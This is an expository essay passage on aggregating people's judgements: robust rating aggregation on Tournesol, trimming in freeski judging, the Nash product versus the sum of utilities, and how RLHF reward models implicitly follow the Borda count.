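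In this model, a new comparison widens the gap between two videos' scores only if it favours the better video more strongly than the current scores predict. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version that learns from both comparisons and ratings, where a rating is treated as a comparison with an imaginary video of neutral quality. In simulations with a fixed number of questions, using both worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system chose which of them to compare.

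Fageot and colleagues also prove that changing a single comparison or rating can move the scores only by a limited amount, provided the answers have a maximum size. A stronger pull towards zero tightens this limit but makes the scores fit the data less closely. The limit applies to each answer separately, so someone who submits a thousand comparisons could still have a large effect. Limiting each person's influence on the final scores requires a further step.

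### Putting raters on a common scale

Personal scores are not yet comparable between people. One person may spread their scores widely and another narrowly, and each person's zero depends on which videos they compared. Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, which worked in the three-person example, can fail when people have scored different videos.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, give an example with four videos on whose quality everyone agrees. Half the raters score only the first three videos and the other half only the last three, and the two groups use different scales:

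| Video | True score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1, scaled 0 to 1 | Group 2, scaled 0 to 1 | After rescaling between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | – | 0 | – | −0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 6 | – | 1 | 1.17 |

Video 3 gets the maximum from group 1 only because that group never saw video 4. If group 1 had one more member than group 2, the median score would be 1 for both videos, even though everyone would rank them in the same order. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule can always recover preferences that everybody shares if it rescales each person's scores without using anyone else's.

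Their algorithm, Mehestan, compares raters using the videos they have in common. Tournesol uses an adapted version of it. Mehestan first scales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, then compares the gaps between scores. If another rater's gaps between shared videos are on average twice as large as mine, that counts as a vote to double my scale. In the example, both groups put a gap of 0.67 between videos 2 and 3, so nobody's scale needs stretching. Mehestan then compares the levels of the scores in the same way. Group 1 scores both shared videos 0.33 higher than group 2 does, so the algorithm moves group 1's scores down by 0.17 and group 2's up by 0.17. The two groups then agree on videos 2 and 3, and the gaps between the four videos are back in their true proportions of 1 to 2 to 1.

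This calculation assumes that Mehestan takes a plain average of the raters' votes about scale and level. A plain average would let an attacker distort everyone else's scale, so Mehestan limits each rater's influence when combining these votes as well as when computing the final score.

### A limit on each rater's influence

A plain mean does not limit how far one rater can move the result. With n raters, changing one score by d changes the mean by d/n, so if scores are unbounded, one rater can produce any mean. A fixed scale helps only when there are many raters. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of four raters can still move the mean by up to 2.5 points.

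Allouah and colleagues call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing everything one rater has submitted changes no video's score by more than L:

|Vote_a(θ) − Vote_a(θ without rater n)| ≤ L

for every video a, every rater n and every possible set of scores θ. It follows that F attackers can move a score by at most F · L. The definition doesn't require the rule to ignore attackers, because for some videos the attackers may be the only raters.

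Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the ordinary median meets this definition. The median resists a few extreme scores when there are many honest ones, but if a video has only one rater, the median is that person's score. Even with many raters, if half of them are at one end and half at the other, one more vote can move the median to either end.

Their solution is a regularised median, which is the value of z that minimises

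z²/(2L) + Σₙ |z − θₙ|

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. Each rater pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away the score is, and z settles where the pulls balance. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one contributor, one unit force" in their description of Tournesol's 2021 algorithm. The first term adds a spring that pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. Removing one rater changes the total pull by at most 1, so z moves by at most L before the spring balances the change. A rater who switches from one extreme to the other reverses their pull, which can move z by up to 2L.

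Allouah and colleagues also define a mean that limits each rater's influence. It first computes a regularised median as a centre, using a quarter of the usual L. If a score is more than L · n/4 from the centre, the rule moves it to the edge of that range. It then takes the mean. With few raters, the range is narrow, so no single rater can move the result much. The range widens as more people take part, until it contains every score. If all scores lie within Δ of zero, the result equals the plain mean once there are at least 8Δ/L raters. Mehestan uses this clipped mean to set scales and levels, and the regularised median to combine the final scores.

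Suppose three people give a video 8, 9 and 10, and a fourth gives it 0. The trimmed mean below drops the highest and lowest scores, and the 0.2 quantile is the lowest score that at least 20 per cent of raters are at or below. For the last two rules, L is 0.1 and a score of 5 counts as neutral:

| Rule | 8, 9, 10 | 0, 8, 9, 10 | −100, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 6.75 | −18.25 |
| Trimmed mean | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
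| Median | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 quantile | 8 | 0 | −100 |
| Regularised median | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Clipped mean | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.10 |

A score of 0 from the fourth rater lowers the mean by 2.25 points, and a score of −100, if the scale allows it, lowers the mean by more than 27. In both cases, the trimmed mean and the median fall by half a point. But the trimmed mean drops only one score from each end, so it protects against only one attacker. If a fifth rater also gave −100, the trimmed mean would fall to −27.7, while the median would be 8.

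The regularised rules hardly move, but the three people who liked the video barely affect them either. With L at 0.1, ten raters who all like a video can raise its regularised median at most one point above neutral. This damping weakens as more people rate the video. With 60 raters in the same proportions, the regularised median reaches 8. With 400, the clipped mean reaches 6.75, the same as the plain mean.

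The limit applies to each account, so fifty fake accounts could move a score by 5 points. Tournesol therefore tries to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Hoang and colleagues describe a list of trusted email domains, such as those of EPFL and the World Health Organization. The list leaves out Gmail because anyone can open many accounts there. They admit that this excludes most potential contributors. Tournesol widens access by letting contributors vouch for one another, and its current pipeline uses both email domains and vouches to set each person's voting rights. Limiting influence thus depends on a judgement about whom to trust, and that judgement can't come from a formula for combining scores.

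### Testing the influence limit

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Honest voters all had the same underlying preferences, but each used a different scale and scored only some of the items. The researchers measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true scores. The plain median failed because it ignored the differences in scale. Rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 before taking the median also failed, even when voters scored many items. Mehestan succeeded once voters had scored enough of the same items, but it did worse than the 0-to-1 rescaling when they had very few in common.

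Another test included malicious voters, who scored every item and all submitted the same random scores. Each honest voter scored only about 8 per cent of the items. If 10 per cent of the voters are malicious, a typical item has about 15 malicious scores and 11 honest ones, so the attackers determine an ordinary median. Mehestan tolerated the attackers much better with L set to 0.1 than with no limit, and the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers.

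The test is encouraging partly because the method worked with far fewer raters than the formal guarantee requires. In the four-video example, the theorem guarantees recovery of the shared preferences at L = 0.1 only if each video has more than 1,280 raters, while the simulation had 150 voters in total. But both the theorem and the simulation assume that honest people agree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule that limits each voter's influence can guarantee recovery of the view of a mere majority, and they leave open how far strategic voters could exploit Mehestan.

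### An error, an attack or a sincere minority

A low score may be a mistake, an attack or an honest disagreement. In the example, the fourth rater, who gave the video 0, may have moved the slider the wrong way or may be trying to lower the ranking of a rival's video. Or the video may give medical advice, and the fourth rater may be the only doctor in the group. As in the three-person example, trimming treats all these cases alike, and the trimmed mean is 8.5 in each.

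If 400 people score the video and 100 of them give it 0, few of those zeros are likely to be mistakes, but choosing a rule is no easier. The median and a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the scores from each end are both still 8.5, and they would be the same if those 100 people had given the video a 7. The clipped mean is 6.75 and would be higher with those 7s, which makes it fairer to a sincere minority but also easier for 100 coordinated attackers to exploit. Mehestan's last step is a regularised median, so a minority of this size can lose almost all its influence on the final score.

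Tournesol lets contributors rate their confidence in a comparison from 0 to 3, and records how long they took and how they moved the slider. This information can help show whether an extreme score reflects a sincere view. A platform could also ask the person to confirm an unusual answer or give a reason. None of this settles how much a sincere minority should count, which is a question of fairness rather than data quality.

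### Choosing a quantile

One way to make that decision explicit is to replace the median, which is the 0.5 quantile, with another quantile q. Each rater whose score is above the current value then pulls it up with a force of q, and each rater whose score is below pulls it down with a force of 1 − q. At q = 0.2, a downward pull is four times as strong as an upward one, so a video needs about four satisfied raters for every dissatisfied one to keep a high score. Adding the same spring as before limits each person's influence, because no rater pulls with a force greater than 1.

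The choice of quantile matters most for videos that divide people. Suppose five raters give one video scores of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and another 1, 2, 9, 10 and 10. The second video ranks higher by the median (9 against 7) but lower by the 0.3 quantile (2 against 6). A low quantile in effect lets a minority block recommendations, while a high one lets a minority of enthusiasts promote videos that others dislike.

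On politicised topics, where opinions are often split, the choice of quantile can have political effects. A platform that lowers the quantile to avoid recommending divisive content will also recommend less content that a majority considers important but a minority rejects.

### Trimming on judging panels

Tournesol's simulations take the attackers' behaviour as given, but a rule may also change how people vote. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) looked for this effect in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic sport in which judges score each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, each run's score was the average of five judges' scores. The sport then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began to drop the highest and lowest scores.

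Some athletes had a judge from their own country on the panel. Krumer and colleagues compared these judges' scores with those of the other judges for the same run, allowing for differences in how strict judges are. Their data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs from the 2012/13 to the 2023/24 season. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

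However, the fall of 0.240 points is not itself statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 0.6 points to a slight rise. In men's finals the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points, a significant drop, but in women's finals it only fell from 0.477 to 0.468.

How often compatriot judges gave the highest score is consistent with the overall averages. If judges were unbiased, a compatriot would give the highest score 20 per cent of the time on a panel of five and 16.7 per cent on a panel of six. Before the change, compatriots did so about 28 per cent of the time for both men and women. Afterwards, the share was 19.4 per cent for men and 21.2 per cent for women, and only the women's figure was still significantly higher than expected from unbiased judges.

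The larger panel can't explain much of this. Krumer and colleagues show that adding a sixth judge could mechanically reduce the measured bias by at most 20 per cent, but the estimated fall was 66 per cent. Around the 2019/20 season, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores. The alert might also have discouraged favouritism, and its effect is harder to rule out, although the researchers note that judges' scores for the same run did not become more alike afterwards, which counts somewhat against it.

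It isn't obvious why trimming should make a judge more honest, since an exaggerated score can still change the result. In the video example, if the person who gave 8 switches to 10, the trimmed mean rises from 8.5 to 9.5, because the new 10 keeps another high score from being dropped. Krumer and colleagues suggest that reputation may matter, since official results show every judge's scores and mark the dropped ones. If that is the reason, the effect may be weaker on Tournesol, where contributors can keep their comparisons private. The paper also cites two laboratory experiments on dividing a budget. In one, more people voted sincerely under the median than under the mean. In the other, people misreported however much was trimmed, but their reports were closer to their true preferences as trimming increased.

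### Trimming when nobody is cheating

Trimming has a cost if the extreme scores are honest, because it throws away information. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, measured this by asking how much a ranking depends on which reviewers happened to take part. They used scores for 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight reviews. They split each proposal's scores at random into two equal halves, ranked all the proposals once from each half, and counted how often the two rankings disagreed about a pair of proposals. A tie counted as half a disagreement. The averages over 1,000 random splits were:

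| Rule | Disagreement between halves |
|---|---|
| Mean | 36.4% |
| Geometric mean | 36.9% |
| Median | 37.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 37.1% |
| Highest score | 40.9% |
| Lowest score | 44.4% |

The plain mean was the most consistent rule, but its advantage over the median amounts to only about 50 of the 7,021 possible pairs. Random rankings would disagree about half the time, so no rule was very reliable with so few reviews. The median and the trimmed mean have the same result because each half contains three or four scores, and dropping the highest and lowest leaves exactly the scores that determine the median. The experiment therefore compares the mean with only one distinct robust rule.

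The poor result for the lowest score matters when choosing a quantile, because a very low quantile gives nearly the same answer. A rule that lets the harshest reviewer decide depends heavily on who that reviewer is. A platform that uses a low quantile to protect minorities therefore needs many raters per video, or its scores will depend largely on chance.

Berker and colleagues found a clearer drawback of trimming in rankings of projects for ALMA, a large radio telescope. In each of two application rounds, more than 1,600 reviewers ranked ten proposals each. Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before taking a Borda count made the results less consistent than those of an ordinary Borda count. A consistent rule isn't necessarily fair or accurate, since it could ignore the same minority every time. Still, trimming seems worthwhile mainly where people have a motive to exaggerate, as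 judges do when scoring their compatriots, and less so where extreme scores are usually sincere.

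## Sum or product: which compromise people prefer

An alternative to capping or trimming is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. This rule, called the Nash product, picks the outcome with the largest product. It tends to avoid outcomes that are terrible for anyone, because one very low utility makes the whole product low. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) showed people cases in which the sum and the product favour different proposals and asked which proposal was the best compromise.

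They write both rules for groups that may differ in size. A is the set of groups, C the set of options, uₐ(c) the utility of option c for group a, and bₐ the group's size or voting power. Their "Utilitarian Sum" picks

argmax over c in C of Σₐ uₐ(c) × bₐ

and the Nash product picks

argmax over c in C of Πₐ uₐ(c)^bₐ

where "argmax" means the option with the highest value and Π means "multiply together". Taking logarithms turns the second formula into Σₐ log uₐ(c) × bₐ, which has the same winner. The Nash product is therefore also a sum, but of the logarithms of utilities. A rise from 1 to 2 counts for as much as a rise from 50 to 100, so gains to people who have little count for more.

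### Scale and zero point

In the three-person example, the product picks C, as the sum does. The three utilities for A are 5.9, 5.4 and 2.6, which multiply to 82.8, while B gets 50.3 and C gets 108.9. If each person's utilities are shifted so that their worst outcome counts as zero, the product picks A instead. The shift subtracts 3.6 from each of P1's and P2's utilities and 1.4 from each of P3's, so A gets 2.3 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 4.97. B and C both get 0, because each is somebody's worst outcome.

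| Utilities | Sum: A, B, C | Winner | Product: A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.9, 13.4, 15.6 | C | 82.8, 50.3, 108.9 | C |
| P1's multiplied by 10 | 67.0, 65.6, 48.0 | A | 828, 503, 1,089 | C |
| Each person's worst outcome set to 0 | 5.3, 4.8, 7.0 | C | 4.97, 0, 0 | A |

Multiplying P1's utilities by ten multiplies every outcome's product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a food recommender for households that share a pantry, points out that the sum can favour a member whose utilities are scaled up. The product therefore has an advantage when, as in the heart study, people's answers don't reveal how large their utilities should be compared with other people's. But subtracting a constant from one person's utilities can change the ranking by product, though not the ranking by sum, so using the product means choosing a zero point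 for each person's utilities instead of a scale.

In bargaining theory, the zero is the disagreement point, or what each party gets if they fail to agree. A party with a better fallback has more influence. If P1 and P2 would each have 1.1 points without an agreement and P3 would have nothing, A beats C under the product rule, by 53.7 to 52.5. Moore and colleagues argue that assessing a fallback is not very different from assessing the other utilities. That seems right for a negotiation with a clear status quo, although the rule then favours whoever is already better off. It is less convincing for survey scores, where 0 is just the bottom of a researcher's scale.

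Another option is to set the zero at the worst available outcome, as *GT-HarmBench* (2026) does in a set of two-player games for testing AI models. The choice can then depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to the example, with a utility of 0 for all three people. Each person's zero returns to its original place, and the winner changes from A to C.

With the product, scoring each person's worst outcome as 0 also gives everyone a veto. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Moulin describes five people choosing background music for their office. Two of them get a utility of 0 from music they dislike, and no programme suits them both, so the product is 0 whatever the group chooses. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses the sum partly for this reason. Its methods have to protect individuals' data, which is hard if one person with a welfare of 0 can determine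 the whole result. Negative utilities are worse still, because two of them multiply to a positive number.

Moore and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring every utility to be at least 1, arguing that the product breaks down below 1. Any positive minimum would work, since dividing all the utilities by ten doesn't change the ranking. However, adding 1 to every utility can change it.

### What people chose

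The participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, make visits cheaper or add years of life. In one example, the first proposal saves the groups 51, 1 and 1 dollars per visit, the second saves them 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third saves each group 51 dollars. The sums are 53, 203 and 153, so the second proposal has the largest sum, while the products are 51, 10,201 and 132,651, so the third has the largest product.

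The main scenarios used only the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. The researchers sampled 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed and 16 in which they agreed, then set aside five of the 16 because two options had tied. They recruited US workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and admitted only the 646 out of 3,239 who passed a test on reading charts. Each of the four versions of the survey had 102 participants, who judged four scenarios each. One version included a chart in which the sum appears as an area, one a chart in which the product appears as the volume of a box, one both charts and one neither. Converted to percentages, the results were:

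| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the remaining option | Chose the shared winner when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The preference for the product doesn't seem to come from the charts, since it was strongest among people who saw the chart designed to represent the sum. Without charts, many participants apparently struggled with the numbers. Only 42 per cent picked the option that both rules favoured, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

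The sum may have been tied in some of the 18 scenarios where the two rules disagreed. With three equal groups and these three outcomes, the rules can have different clear winners only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while another gives everyone 51. Moore and colleagues also tested a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. The smallest penalty they tried is too weak to change the sum's choice in such a case, yet it removed 10 of the 18 disagreements. In those ten scenarios, the sum probably rated the top options equally, so people who chose the product's option weren't rejecting the sum. Ties can't easily explain the whole result, because the researchers report the same trend for scenarios with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101, where ties are rare.

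People also preferred the product's choice to that of a rule that protects only the worst-off group. The comparison with the sum that penalises inequality is less decisive. At two moderate penalty settings, the penalised sum and the product made the same choice in every scenario, so people's answers can't show which rule they prefer.

The wording may have favored the product, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. In the language-model version of the task, the instructions also included a statement that several parties may have to accept a slightly worse outcome to balance the group's desires. Asking which proposal does the most good might have produced different answers.

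A more basic difficulty is that the outcomes were dollars, days, minutes and years, which are not utilities. A utilitarian who thinks that each extra dollar matters less than the one before could also prefer 51 dollars for every group to 101 dollars for two groups and 1 dollar for the third. If utility is the logarithm of the amount saved, adding utilities gives the same ranking as multiplying dollars. The study is good evidence that people dislike adding raw quantities when one group gets almost nothing, but it doesn't show that they would object to adding utilities.

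### Language models, then and since

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to five language models, the newest from February 2024. GPT-4 chose the option with the highest product 83 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the version, and never the one with the highest sum. When the same option had both the highest sum and the highest product, GPT-4 chose it only 40 to 65 per cent of the time, even though it did well when asked directly for the largest area or volume. It may have been choosing proposals that looked equal instead of applying either rule.

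These results are dated, as all five models are several generations old. In a later, related test, Hosseini and Khanna (2025, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*) asked four models to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. The models rarely proposed the most equal division on their own, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked it from a list of options. Moore and colleagues also gave models a list of options, so their results may not predict what a model would propose on its own.

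*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people who had judged whether their own share of a pirate treasure was acceptable. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4. Unlike people, the models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense. Neither study compares the sum with the product, so they don't show which rule newer models come closer to.

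### How often the rules disagree

Moore and colleagues also counted disagreements in existing data, including a system that judges actions by adding up values. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, trained a language model called Kaleido to list the values, rights and duties that bear on an action. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour. The system's verdict on an action a is

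V(a) = Σᵥ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

where R(v|a) is the relevance of value v to the action and V(v|a) is its valence, meaning how far it supports or opposes the action. This is a weighted sum over values, with no people in it. Moore and colleagues treated each value as a group, its relevance as voting power and its degrees of support for each verdict as utilities.

The sum and the product gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or 1.5 per cent. The paper prints this as 15 per cent, apparently because a decimal point is missing. The rate was 0.7 per cent in data from the Moral Machine and 1.0 per cent in a small set of ratings by different demographic groups. *GT-HarmBench* similarly finds that the sum, the product and the lowest payoff largely agree in its games, and in its main results it scores models only against the sum.

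Low rates suggest that the choice of rule seldom matters for data like these, and that better inputs might change more verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues found that people accepted about 92 per cent of the valence labels from Kaleido's main version. The model's relevance scores correlated at only 0.30 with the share of people who considered a value relevant. Errors of this size could easily affect more than 1.5 per cent of verdicts.

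But the rate also depends on how Moore and colleagues prepared the data. In their worked example, the degrees of support run from 1 to 2, so that none falls below the floor of 1. A logarithm is almost a straight line over that range. If the scores and their logarithms are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they never differ by more than 0.09, which left little room for the two rules to give different results. When the researchers generated scenarios with outcomes between 1 and 101, the rules gave different results 17 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that their figures are only ballpark estimates for this reason.

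The same example shows the kind of case in which the rules disagree. Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, hoping to patch up the couple's relationship. Five values, including honesty and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived, oppose this with the maximum score of 2. Most of the other six support it with scores between 1.6 and 1.9. The sum opposes the flowers and the product supports them, because a few extra tenths on an already strong score matter less in the product.

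In a million such judgements, the choice of rule would change a system's verdict about 15,000 times. Whether that matters depends on what is at stake in those cases, which this number doesn't measure. A designer could run both rules on the system's own data and read the cases where they differ. If most of them are close calls like Owen's flowers, either rule is defensible. But if most of them leave one group with almost nothing, the choice of rule needs a moral argument.

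### Total welfare or agreement

Moore and colleagues call the sum utilitarian and the product contractualist. Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total welfare it brings, while contractualists ask whether everyone affected could agree to it. Both approaches depend on how people fare under an outcome, unlike the distance-based compromises in the European surveys.

Suppose the health department's figures are years of life. Choosing 51 years for every group over 1, 101 and 101 takes 50 years from each of two groups to give 50 to the third. A utilitarian who values all years equally will object to the net loss. A contractualist can reply that the group that would get only one year has no good reason to accept the larger total. Moore and colleagues also criticise the sum for "fanaticism", meaning that a minority with strong opinions can sway it. The product is less prone to this, but in the three-person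 example with the original zero, P3's 8.4 for C makes C win under both rules. Critics of the product, such as the philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, whom the paper cites, think it is too conservative.

It is also debatable whether the product represents contractualism. The researchers chose it because it is the standard model of bargaining and always gives an answer, while some of the turn-taking games they considered favoured whoever moved first. But a bargain partly reflects who would lose least by walking away, which is a poor guide to what people could reasonably accept. The philosopher John Rawls also reasoned from an imagined agreement, but arrived at a rule that puts the worst-off first. According to *FairFRESH*, the Nash axioms that single out the product also assume a convex set of possible results. This holds if the parties can mix outcomes, for instance by lottery, but not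 if they must choose one of three fixed outcomes.

Moulin derives the product without bargaining, by asking how a benevolent dictator should rank outcomes. The ranking must not depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. It must stay the same when everyone's unit of utility changes by the same factor. Narrowing the gap between two people, with their total unchanged, must never make an outcome worse. Among rules without sudden jumps, these conditions leave a family that runs from the sum towards a rule that puts the worst-off first, with the product in between. On this reading, someone who supports the product cares about total welfare but gives extra weight to people who have little.

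### Intuition as evidence

A majority preference for the product's choices would not prove that the product is the right rule. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman sets out, then answers, the sceptical argument that evolution may have given us emotional shortcuts that don't track anything of moral importance. Ronzoni and Valentini give intuitions a limited role through reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. An intuition then has some authority, but further argument can overturn it.

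Under that method, the survey is a useful starting point because it replaces one philosopher's reaction to a hand-picked case with many people's reactions to a sample of cases. The participants were, however, all American adults who were good at reading charts. Popular support also matters in practice, because a public body or an AI system that acts for many people needs a rule those people can accept, whether or not their intuitions reveal a moral truth.

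But the participants endorsed proposals, not a formula, and Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone was multiplying in their head. Several rules would have recommended the same proposals. The survey also had no question about the product's dependence on a zero point. Someone who likes the equal split might still object on learning that an option nobody wants can change which outcome wins.

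## Language models: what a reward model adds up

In the health department study, people could see how much each group stood to gain. Developers of language models usually ask people only which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), involves no stated value weights and no explicit rule for combining people's views. But raters disagree, so combining their choices into a single score implicitly applies some rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys efforts to identify that rule and find better ones.

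### From comparisons to a trained model

Write r(y) for the reward model's score for answer y. The model assumes that a rater prefers y to another answer z with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney exchange study, with the scores on a logarithmic scale. Training looks for the scores that minimise the logistic loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

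The sum runs over all recorded comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower.

The next stage of training raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of answer y would be

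π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y))

where π₀(y) is the original probability and k sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Because the push is exponential, small gaps in score can have large effects. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and score 0.47, 0 and −0.47. With k at 1, the model gives them 50, 31 and 19 per cent of the time. With k at 10, it gives the top answer 99 per cent of the time.

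### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose we know, for every pair of answers, the share P(y over z) of raters who prefer y to z. Suppose also that every pair comes up equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score it likes, independently of the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is then proportional to

Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

where the sum runs over all the answers, and comparing y with itself counts as half a win. At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer, so

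Σ_z P(y over z) = Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the average number of answers that raters rank below y, plus one half. Apart from that half, it is y's Borda count divided by the number of raters. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

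If some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, the left side becomes y's average win rate against a randomly drawn competing answer. The scores then depend on which competing answers the developer included.

In the example with three people and outcomes A, B and C, the Borda counts are 4, 3 and 2. The scores that minimise the loss are 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so a language model trained hard to maximise them would almost always choose A. C has the highest sum of utilities, but a comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another.

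Real choices do carry some trace of intensity, because people are less consistent when two options are nearly equal. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, divided by ten so that they lie between 0 and 1. A number β, which multiplies the utilities, measures how consistently people choose. The average win rates are then:

| Consistency (β) | A | B | C | Highest score |
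|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 49.0% | 51.5% | C |
| 5 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 48.5% | A |
| 10 | 56.2% | 53.8% | 40.0% | A |
| No errors | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | A |

At β = 1, P3 picks C over A 64 per cent of the time, while P1 picks A over C 56 per cent of the time, so P3's stronger preference has more effect. At β = 10, the figures are 99.7 and 91 per cent. P3's choice is now almost certain, so it can't count for much more than P1's. In this example, the reward model tracks total utility best when the raters are least reliable.

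Breadth of support matters as well as intensity. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others strongly dislike. That may suit a system with many users, though critics complain that the Borda count rewards blandness.

### Majority labels

Many developers collect several opinions on the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Suppose 60 raters rank answer G above H above K, and another 40 rank H above K above G:

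| Rule | G | H | K | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 120 | 140 | 40 | H |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | G |

H is everybody's first or second choice. G wins both its contests by 60 to 40, although 40 people rank it last. Majority voting records these narrow wins the same way as H's unanimous win over K. Doing so is sensible if the minority's labels are mistakes, for example about a point of fact. If those labels reflect different values, the vote discards them before training starts.

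In the three-person example nothing changes, because A beats both B and C by two votes to one.

### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often writes the same answer in several ways. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find. Suppose K in the last example is H with one clumsy sentence. Without K, G would beat H 60 to 40 and get the higher score. Adding K puts H ahead, because all 100 raters prefer H to its clumsy copy, and a win over a copy counts as much in the Borda count as a win over G.

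Adding indistinguishable copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose K is again a different answer, and there are three more copies of H. G gets 60 votes against each of the four versions of H and 60 against K, for a total of 300 points. Each version of H gets 40 points against G, 100 against K and 150 from its ties with the other copies, for a total of 290. G now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

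Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split a weight between them. With these weights and a penalty on large scores, adding a near-duplicate provably changes the other scores very little, as long as people's preferences change gradually from one answer to a similar one. The guarantee depends on a good measure of similarity. Two pieces of medical advice might differ only by the word "not", and if the measure places them close together, the method will treat opposite answers as near-duplicates.

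### Ranking an answer below one that everyone likes less

If the reward model can give every answer its own score, it respects unanimity, because an answer that everybody prefers to another always has a higher Borda count. Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they compute scores from features that answers share. This is how they can score answers that no rater has seen.

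In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They assume each rater's preferences also follow a weighted sum of these features, and they call the resulting problem linear social choice. They prove that a model fitted with the logistic loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

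Their construction can be put into numbers. Two-thirds of the raters give two features the weights (1, 1), and the rest give them (−1, 0). Besides L, M and N, the data contain a near copy of each, of which the table shows only N′:

| Answer | Features | Value to two-thirds of raters | Value to one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
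| N | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N′ | −0.001, 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0005 |

The larger group ranks L above M above N, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The loss is lowest when each score is 0.47 above the next, and the only weights that achieve this are 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The near copies barely change these weights. N′ has slightly less of the first feature than N, so it scores lower, even though all the raters prefer it. The training data include this preference, but N and N′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

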